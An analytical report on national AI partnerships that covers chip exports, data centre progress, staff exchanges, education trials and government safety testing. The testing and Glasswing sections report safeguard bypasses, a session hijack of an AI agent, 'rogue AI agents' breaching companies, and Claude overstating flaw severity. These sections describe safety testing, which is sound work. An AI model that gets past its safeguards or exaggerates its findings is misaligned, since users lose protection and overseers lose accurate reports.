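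The department opened a second route on 30 November for single deals, in which companies need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This probably suits partner countries better, since many already have a cloud provider or a data centre. The department is also setting up a centre as the main national gateway for these exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

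Critics doubt that the programme changes much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use it as a tool of economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. They wrote in June, before the department chose the consortia, but later evidence mostly supports their doubts. OpenAI's partnership with the UAE is almost a year older than the call for proposals. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme backs OpenAI's agreement with Chile, but that agreement includes no chips, investment or purchases, so it had little need for faster export reviews or federal loans.

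The department argues that exports support American jobs, strengthen ties with allies, and lead other countries to build on American technology and standards. Exports could bring the first two benefits even if the companies would have found the customers themselves, but then the programme wouldn't deserve the credit. Its help probably matters most for an expensive project in a country that can't borrow cheaply and has a good offer from a Chinese supplier. An American loan or a quick decision on chip exports could determine which supplier wins such a project.

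Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the programme as sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world" and said in the same statement that it would make America the "indispensable engine" of AI for its partners. These claims seem hard to reconcile, at least for a country that wants to be able to do without foreign permission. *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, an opinion piece in the Financial Times, predicts that partner governments will lose expertise at home and become captive to the president's priorities. A government could avoid at least the loss of expertise by keeping its own engineers on the project.

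The US government has much more power when a project needs chips. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000, two-thirds of the maximum, are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

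Even QAI's share comes with conditions. The agreement sets rules on physical security and remote access, and requires checks on who the customers are. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, will monitor compliance. Earlier deals in the region had similar rules. In return for access to Nvidia chips, the UAE also had to agree to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres.

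Remote access is a concern because a Chinese company that can't legally import Nvidia's best chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule of 15 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions this way, and to bring the controls on remote use closer to those on shipping chips.

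The rule could affect the finances of the largest projects. The UAE has roughly ten million people and is unlikely to need 5 gigawatts of AI computing for itself, so it would have to sell most of it abroad. Each restriction on customers makes that harder. Restrictions on Chinese customers are the most likely to matter, because those customers want the computing and have few other ways to get the best chips.

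### What a Chinese model offers instead

A government that uses an open-weight Chinese model gets the weights but has to find its own data centre, chips and staff, which is the opposite of OpenAI's package. AI Singapore, for instance, can run its Qwen-based SEA-LION model where it likes and keep using it if Alibaba stops publishing new models.

The two offers compare as follows.

| Layer | OpenAI for Countries | A downloaded Qwen model |
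|---|---|---|
| Building, power and chips | Help in some countries, with US export permission | The country finds its own |
| Operation | OpenAI or a partner can help | Local staff or a hired cloud company |
| Weights | OpenAI keeps them | The country has its own copy |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI's rules apply | The country decides, within the licence |
| Applications | Joint pilots and technical advice | The country builds or buys its own |

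Many users seem to like the Chinese approach. On OpenRouter, a platform that sends requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. This growth shows that many people find the models good enough to use. It is weak evidence of what governments will choose, because developers on such a platform can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, while governments often buy through long contracts.

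Lawfare also argues that three years of American chip controls failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models, and may have sped up China's progress. If so, limits on chips will do little to stop Chinese models from appealing to partner countries. But the models still need chips to run on, and a country that wants to offer a large model to millions of people will often need Nvidia's. Washington can then set conditions, as it did with the UAE. It is unclear whether the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China would stop an Emirati ministry from downloading Qwen.

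The Chinese offer of model weights is often better value for a ministry with good engineers and a few servers. A ministry that lacks these would get little from the weights, and OpenAI's help with training and applications might be worth the loss of control. Huawei's cloud version of DeepSeek provides some of what such a ministry lacks, but a country that uses it is again renting access, this time from a Chinese company.

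### What has been built

The largest promises in these partnerships are about data centres, and most have not yet been fulfilled. The table shows their status in early December 2026. The Loughton, Qatari and Saudi projects aren't part of OpenAI for Countries, but they show how similar plans have fared.

| Project | What was announced | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | May 2025: 1 gigawatt, at a cost of $30 billion, as the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus | Buildings for the first 200 megawatts complete; equipment tests starting |
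| Stargate Norway, Narvik | July 2025: 230 megawatts and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | OpenAI out since April 2026; Microsoft due to rent 30,000 more chips from 2027 |
| Stargate UK, north-east England | September 2025: 8,000 chips, rising to 31,000 | Paused since April 2026, with no restart date |
| Nscale data centre, Loughton, England | A £2 billion site, with Microsoft involved | Microsoft out since October 2026; grid power delayed to the 2030s |
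| Chips for Qatar | November 2026: up to 300,000 through 2028 | US agreement to authorise exports; no announced deliveries |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 gigawatts | On schedule, according to the company; seeking a first $2.5 billion in September 2026 |

Abu Dhabi is furthest ahead. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished two buildings and is preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers are now commissioning the site, testing power, cooling and other systems before regular use. The two completed buildings account for a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

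Microsoft took over the Stargate Norway data centre after OpenAI, which wanted about half the capacity, never reached an agreement with Nscale (Quartz, 2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) adds that Microsoft's 30,000 chips come on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment to the same campus. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* calls the result "a far cry from the original plans". This is true of OpenAI's role, but a data centre that Microsoft rents may be worth nearly as much to the town of Narvik as one that OpenAI rents. The owners could replace one customer with another because they hadn't built the site around a single company's model.

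Britain has gained less so far, as OpenAI has paused its Stargate UK data center project. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the company attributed the pause to high electricity prices and uncertainty over AI copyright rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions" allowed long-term investment, and adds that the company was cutting back ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* also suggests that wider uncertainties contributed, and notes that the project was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government.

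Energy prices alone probably don't explain the pause. OpenAI could have checked British electricity prices before it announced the project in September 2025, and it seems to have prepared little. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company apparently hadn't visited a key site before the announcement. An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where a supercomputer was supposed to go. OpenAI probably announced the project before deciding whether to pay for it.

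BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) called Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton a blow to Britain's AI ambitions. An obvious possible cause is the wait for grid power. Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports that the site won't be connected until the 2030s, although Nscale says it remains committed. This fits the modelling by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, in which delay did more damage than expensive electricity. If the British government wants such projects back, it would probably do better to speed up grid connections than to subsidise electricity.

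Saudi Arabia has the largest target in the table and the least certain funding. الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Saudi newspaper report, says that Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. If each gigawatt cost $30 billion, as in Abu Dhabi, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion, and the first round would cover about 1.4% of that. Humain can build in stages and raise more money for each, but it has to find customers for every stage in a region where Iranian attacks damaged three data centres in March.

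## How do people and skills move between developers and governments?

Many of the promised data centres are still unbuilt, but people and skills have already begun to move between developers and governments. Developers' engineers work with civil servants, teachers learn to use a developer's tools, and a few well-known former officials have taken jobs with developers. Government officials rarely get secondments to developers, which are temporary postings after which they would return to government.

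The table shows the usual arrangements, though terms vary.

| Movement | Example | Who usually pays | Who directs the work | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineers work with a ministry | Anthropic at Britain's Government Digital Service | The company, or the ministry through a contract | Both | Working software and some know-how |
| Officials or researchers go to a company | Internships for Korean students, which Google DeepMind is exploring | The company or the home institution | The company | Knowledge of how a developer works |
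| Public employees receive training | Kazakhstan's teachers | The developer, the ministry or both | The ministry | Skills, partly tied to one product |
| People change jobs for good | George Osborne, once a British minister, now at OpenAI | The new employer | The new employer | Nothing, unless people also move into government |

### Engineers in government

In January 2026 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the website for public services. The assistant runs on Claude and will start by helping people find work and training. Anthropic said its engineers would work alongside civil servants throughout, so that the government could maintain the system independently. The promise is useful because anyone can check later whether civil servants can repair and change the assistant without those engineers. Even if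 they can, the assistant will still need Anthropic's model.

Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" to UK government departments and to the Incubator for AI, the government's own team of AI engineers. The agreement lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments. The Incubator is already trying out Extract, a tool that uses Google's Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, say one document takes up to two hours by the current method and 40 seconds with Extract. That is up to 180 times faster, not counting any time a planner spends checking the result.

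Meta has paid for outside experts to work in government without sending its own staff. It gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, for a year-long fellowship. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025), fellows belong to the institute but work within a DSIT team. Dunton (2026), in *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*, names four university academics and one of the institute's own data scientists. If these five are the whole group, the grant averages $200,000 per fellow.

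Meta may gain some users, since the UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* gives Meta's Llama as an example of the models fellows will use. But the fellows are writing open-source tools, some of which will run offline, so the government can keep using them without Meta's help. This arrangement probably leaves the government less dependent on the company that paid for it than the other British arrangements do.

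In Singapore, OpenAI is hiring forward-deployed engineers, who work directly with customers to fit AI into their systems. According to *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), the lab will grow to more than 200 roles over "the next few years". Its engineers will work on finance and healthcare as well as public services, so ministries will have to share them.

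In April 2026, South Korea's government asked Google to send at least 10 engineers from its American headquarters to a planned AI campus in Seoul. Reuters reported, citing a presidential adviser, that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would consider the request. Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea* described the response as positive. Any engineers who come will work alongside Korean academics and startups in Google's building rather than in a ministry.

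When a company's engineers work in government, civil servants learn to build with its model, and the company learns how the service works and what the ministry might want to buy next. The company can use much of this knowledge in other countries, but the ministry's new skills are less useful elsewhere if they concern only one supplier's product.

### What "exchange" usually means

The exchanges promised in these agreements are mostly meetings, shared findings or training. The "technical exchanges" that Koh describes between Anthropic and Singapore are about evaluating the company's models. Anthropic's agreement with South Korea covers tests in Korean and information about cyber threats, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*. Both sides can share information under such agreements without moving any staff. Neither DSIT's memorandum with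 Google DeepMind nor MDDI's account of the OpenAI agreement mentions posting officials to the company.

South Korea may come closest to a two-way arrangement. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) mentions "exploring internship opportunities" for Korean students. The news aggregator Particle.news's summary, *South Korea and Google DeepMind Partner on AI for Science*, also lists researcher exchanges among the terms. Internships could bring useful experience back to Korea or lead to jobs at Google.

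A government would benefit from posting an official inside a developer. In six months, the official could learn what the developer's models cost to run and how it decides that a model is ready for release, and would negotiate better afterwards. The developer might refuse the posting for that reason, or to protect its trade secrets and security.

Training is much easier to arrange, and Google DeepMind's national partnerships offer a lot of it. In Singapore, the company will train researchers to use AI tools that suggest scientific hypotheses. It has also given Gemini for Education to all teachers from primary school to junior college, according to Google DeepMind's *Strengthening Singapore's AI Future* (2026). The company and Singapore have also worked together on a model that detects scams. In India, Google DeepMind has partnered with institutions on science and learning, though its overview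 gives the partnership only one line.

The largest training numbers often come from programmes that predate the partnership. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) counts 28,000 Singaporeans trained through Google's Skills Ignition programme, which was running before this agreement. A newer part of the programme, which teaches workers to use AI in non-technical jobs, has 600 trainees. Google DeepMind's Korean announcement cites 50,000 scholarships for a basic AI course for job seekers, but Google had already provided them. To measure what a partnership added, a government should count only the people trained because of it.

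Governments can also organise training themselves. Britain's AI Engineering Lab helps public-sector software teams adopt AI coding assistants and trains anyone who uses them, according to the Government Digital Service's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026). Civil servants run the lab, so they can decide which products it teaches and continue the training if a supplier leaves.

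### Education for Countries

OpenAI launched Education for Countries in January 2026 as part of OpenAI for Countries. The first eight members were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, and Italy's conference of university rectors. Singapore joined in May.

OpenAI (2026) supplies ChatGPT Edu, a version of its chatbot for schools and universities, along with training and certificates for teachers and students. It also works with governments on research into how AI affects learning. Teachers usually start before students. University students can already use ChatGPT Edu, while secondary-school students generally begin with small pilots. In Singapore, OpenAI is supporting tools that the education ministry and GovTech are building, including one for learning mother-tongue languages.

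Anthropic has begun similar work, including a national pilot in Iceland that gives teachers Claude for preparing lessons.

The early findings that OpenAI (2026) published in May are mostly about use:

- In Estonia, ChatGPT Edu reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers.
- In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers had used Siraj, an AI education assistant.
- In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators completed training, and nine in ten of those surveyed called ChatGPT Edu useful for work.
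- In Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators in an early survey reported higher productivity, and they estimated a saving of about five hours a week.

Educators in Kazakhstan appear to have used the tool regularly but lightly. In the first month, 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts, about 34 each, or between one and two per working day. This is still high adoption for a new tool, but the figures don't measure whether lessons improved.

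Estimates of time saved also need care. Hassabis and colleagues report that Gemini saved teachers in a Northern Irish pilot an average of 10 hours a week, but a photo caption on the same page gives the saving as "up to 10 hours", which would make 10 hours the maximum rather than the average.

None of OpenAI's May findings measures what students learned. A study with the University of Tartu and Stanford will follow 20,000 Estonian students over time, and OpenAI has promised to publish the results. But OpenAI had put ChatGPT Edu into every Estonian secondary school by January, so the researchers may struggle to find similar students without it for comparison. Other members could avoid this problem by choosing at random which schools start first and comparing them with schools still waiting.

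### What trials of AI tutors have found

The most encouraging trial of this kind took place in Sierra Leone, which isn't in OpenAI's programme. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) tested a Gemini feature that guides students through a problem with questions. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in one district. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks.

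In the classes that used Gemini, teachers introduced each lesson, had students work with the model in pairs and then led a class discussion. Teachers in the comparison classes received the same one-day training but taught as usual. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes than in the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The researchers equated this to 1.2 to 1.7 extra years of learning, based on typical progress in poorer countries. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

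Students with stronger prior mathematics skills gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation. On that trend, a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below would gain only 0.06. A national programme with the same pattern would raise the average but widen the gap between stronger and weaker students.

About a fifth of the enrolled students are missing from the final panel of 1,423, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, which reports no link between dropping out and using Gemini. A bigger limitation is that the comparison classes carried on with ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of other changes, including new devices, work in pairs and the excitement that teachers described.

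An American trial had much smaller effects. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning site Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. They randomly assigned low-performing students to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during existing daily remedial mathematics sessions. The tutor was set up to coach students without giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI.

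Students rarely used the tutor for real mathematical discussion. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology can already serve as a good tutor for motivated students, but that most don't use it that way. A separate Stanford study found even less use. According to LA School Report, students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutoring programme in one district and five in another, when they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

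In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, instead emphasises the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. This is a fair estimate of what regular practice might achieve, but the smaller figure is the better guide to what a ministry would get for its money, because the ministry pays for every student who gets access, including those who barely take part. Neither figure separates the AI tutor's effect from that of the rest of Khan Academy.

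The tutoring company Eedi ran a British trial that Hassabis and colleagues describe as exploratory. Students who received short, supervised AI tutoring sessions were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than students with human tutors alone.

The way lessons were run probably explains a lot of the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Gemini classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours of use over the trial, or nearly two hours a week, because teachers built lessons around it. The Tennessee students had to choose to ask Khanmigo for help. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reaches a similar conclusion about Khan Academy in 83 Indian government schools. It argues that educational software often disappoints at scale because schools struggle to fit it into the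 school day, and that better support can produce large gains.

A national programme should therefore budget for classroom support as well as subscriptions. The trials can't predict the effect of Education for Countries, because they tested different products and measured performance in mathematics over periods of eight weeks to two years. They provide little evidence about writing, where a student can more easily hand the whole task to a chatbot.

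### Do partnerships drain the public sector?

A developer that opens an office in a partner country needs staff, and some of the best candidates already work for the government. CNA's *Anthropic to open Singapore office in October, hire locally* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to hire locally for its Singapore office. VOI's *Anthropic Starts Recruitment in Singapore, Signal for the Fierce Competition* lists the pay for a research economist as S$307,200 to S$331,200 a year, roughly US$240,000 to US$260,000. Few ministries can pay a specialist that much below the most senior ranks.

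OpenAI's 200 planned roles are a small number for a whole country, but they would be hard to fill from a small group of experts. They equal about 13% of the 1,500 GovTech engineers who use Claude Code. OpenAI could fill some of the roles from abroad, and its planned bootcamp for mid-career software engineers would add to the supply.

A local office may also keep people in the country who would otherwise leave for California. An engineer who moves from GovTech to OpenAI's Singapore lab still pays taxes in Singapore and may work on its public services, but the government no longer decides what that engineer works on. Nobody seems to have counted how many officials leave because of these partnerships, so a drain on the public sector is plausible but unproven. A government could start to measure it by recording where its AI specialists go when they resign.

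Supporters of partnerships reply that governments couldn't hire such people anyway, so borrowing a company's engineers is better than having none. This is persuasive about people who train frontier models, given their salaries, but less so about people who build applications. Britain's central government has enough AI engineers to lend some to Liverpool, where they will build tools to guide young people into jobs and training (Cabinet Office, *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work*, 2026). Anthropic's engineers are helping to build something similar for GOV.UK. An official profiled in No10 Innovation Fellows' *Meet Our Fellows* also leads a team of AI engineers building tools for government.

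Rwanda or Trinidad and Tobago would find it harder to assemble a team like Britain's, because Britain is large and rich and has a strong technology sector. Smaller countries therefore have a stronger case for borrowing engineers and for insisting that those engineers train their replacements.

### Former officials and future contracts

People who move between governments and developers take contacts and inside knowledge with them. Osborne, who leads OpenAI for Countries, ran Britain's finance ministry until 2016. British rules require former ministers to seek advice on new jobs for two years after leaving office, a period that had ended when Osborne joined OpenAI. The rules are meant to protect the government a minister has left and do not protect other governments that the former minister may later approach on a company's behalf.

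Matt Clifford advised the prime minister on AI and chairs ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and when a conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions.

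Recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions. The chair of an agency that funds a lot of AI research might have to step aside often, and could still see commercially valuable research information that Anthropic's competitors would also want. Onwurah's concern therefore seems reasonable even if Clifford never favours Anthropic.

Clifford also wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, which the British agreements with Anthropic and Google DeepMind are both meant to help deliver. This shows how much one adviser can influence a market where they later work, but it isn't evidence of favouritism, since Clifford joined Anthropic about a year and a half after the plan came out.

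Engineers inside a ministry could affect purchases more directly. DSIT's memorandum states that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in competitions for contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in future purchases. But the same document describes Google exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments while its engineers may be helping them. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 also requires public buyers to identify and reduce conflicts of interest, and to exclude a supplier if they can't otherwise remove its unfair advantage.

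Such rules deal better with bias than with familiarity, because a civil servant who has spent a year building with Gemini may honestly prefer it. Nothing published so far shows that borrowed AI engineers have influenced who wins a contract. But the concern has a precedent, since Microsoft's free consultants helped install the security upgrades that many American agencies later paid for. A ministry could reduce the risk by keeping staff who worked closely with a supplier off the panel that scores its bids, and by giving every bidder the technical documents that the supplier's engineers helped write.

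## Do these partnerships make AI safer?

Many agreements that give governments training, credits or engineers also promise to make AI safer. They could do this by letting governments test models before release, by giving defenders and researchers better tools, or by making access conditional on safety commitments. Testing and software defence have already produced results, though partner countries have played only a small part. Conditional access is mostly still a proposal.

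### Testing before release

The American testing agreements are the best documented. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, said the institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The original two agreements continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

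NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre can test models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, because evaluators learn little about how well a model could write an attack program if it refuses to write one. Experts from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, presumably so that evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

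Only a few findings are public. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the model itself. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, mostly in its safeguards against biological misuse. These cases are good evidence that outside testers find problems developers miss, but they don't show whether testers would recognise a dangerous new ability in time.

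Less may become public from now on. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, adds that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had already reported a plan to move three senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

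This matters to partner countries because Kratsios also promotes American AI exports, so he would be both encouraging foreign governments to adopt American models and overseeing people who test those models for dangers. No published evidence so far shows that anyone has interfered with a result, but a foreign ministry would struggle to detect interference if the centre published nothing.

A more basic objection is that developers take part voluntarily. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements among the centre's tasks, and the published terms give it no power to stop a release. A developer could withdraw, or launch a model despite a bad result. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for such tests in August, weeks after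 rogue AI agents had breached companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result would count as a failure, or what would happen after one.

Supporters can reply that voluntary agreements are easier to update as models change, and that developers benefit from free testing by people with access to secret information. The European Union's trouble getting access to Mythos also suggests that a legal right doesn't guarantee cooperation. These arguments are a fairly strong defence of the American agreements, because Washington can fall back on export controls if a company stops cooperating, whereas a partner country has no such power over a foreign developer.

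### What partner countries receive

Anthropic's memorandum with Australia shows that a partner country may get much less in writing. The text published by the Australian Government promises "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies that include Australia's AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand new capabilities and risks. It doesn't mention early access, joint evaluations or model versions without safeguards, and it is "not intended to have legal effect".

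Anthropic's announcement goes further than the memorandum, saying that the company will share its findings and take part in joint evaluations, and that this mirrors its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which include early access. Anthropic may well do more than the memorandum calls for, but if it stopped, Australia could cite only the company's announcement.

Australia also had little capacity to use early access at first. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the country's institute as still being set up in May, almost two months after the agreement with Anthropic. The overview covers a separate agreement with Britain, under which the two countries aim to share information on AI risks and the best ways to test models. A new institute may gain more from the help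 of experienced British testers than from early access to a model it doesn't yet know how to test.

The table compares the public terms for several governments.

| Government | Safety terms | Early access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Tests before and after release, with five developers | Yes |
| Britain | Early access and shared technical information, according to Anthropic | Yes |
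| Japan | The same, according to Anthropic | Yes |
| Australia | Technical exchanges; Anthropic also promises shared findings and joint evaluations | Not in the memorandum |
| Singapore | Technical exchanges on evaluating models | Not mentioned |
| South Korea | Tests in Korean and information on cyber threats | Not mentioned |
| European Union | A legal right to request access | Hard to get in practice |

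Sceptics may suspect that the safety terms are there to make a commercial agreement look better, and the Australian memorandum gives this view some support. Of its nine specific undertakings, one is about safety and another mentions safety research in passing. The other seven cover economic data, energy, data centres, infrastructure planning, startups, skills, and the use of AI in the public service. Google DeepMind similarly lists security and resilience as one aim of its government partnerships, alongside better public services, science, education and wider access to its technology.

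However, the Australian text rules out preferential treatment in government purchasing, and a company can sell a product and still let outsiders test it honestly. A useful check is whether an institute would keep its access to a company's models if its government stopped buying them. Continued access is more likely under the American arrangements, because one agency tests the models and another negotiates the purchases. A country that puts testing and sales in the same memorandum could separate them too by giving its institute its own testing agreement.

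### Project Glasswing

A developer can also help by giving a risky model to defenders before anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could have used it to break into systems, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start on finding and fixing the flaws.

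Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If three-quarters of the tokens were input, the average price would be $50 per million, and $100 million would buy 2 trillion tokens.

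In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says the new members include providers of power, water and healthcare, and that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung and NATO were among them. The credits would come to $500,000 each if shared equally among the roughly 200 members. The total value of the credits is almost 50 times what Anthropic promised Australian research institutions.

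Most of the named members are companies or nonprofits, so partner countries benefit mainly through widely used software. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have fixed these flaws, so a hospital in Rwanda that installs the updates is safer even if it hasn't signed an agreement.

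By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Some companies fixed theirs quickly. Anthropic reported that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that these scans found 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 serious ones. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90%.

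Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger after about five months. Anthropic had 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger and only 202 were marked fixed, or 0.8% of the total. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by November, 217 were marked fixed and 4,866 more had gone to maintainers. The number of flaws waiting for a fix had therefore more than doubled, while the number fixed had risen by 15.

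Garrity also doubts that Mythos is as accurate as Anthropic claims, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. This evidence is weaker, because those 247 are 9% of the ledger, about what Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 91.4% would produce. Only 45% of the findings with an outcome had been fixed, but maintainers can probably dismiss a false alarm faster than they can repair a real flaw. The evidence is clearer that Claude exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

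Anthropic blames the delay on the need for people to review each finding, and says the main difficulty is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws. That is plausible, since many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. But this bottleneck weakens the case for the head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so as early as December 2026. If attackers get such models while thousands of flaws remain unfixed, finding the flaws early will have helped less than Anthropic hoped. More money for maintainers to fix flaws might do more good now than more credits for finding them.

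In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and disputes the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's launch figures can't settle this, because they compare Mythos with Anthropic's own earlier model. Schneier also criticises Anthropic for withholding details and asking people to trust it. The public ledger partly addresses this complaint, although Garrity found that its totals don't match Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 421 flaws as fixed.

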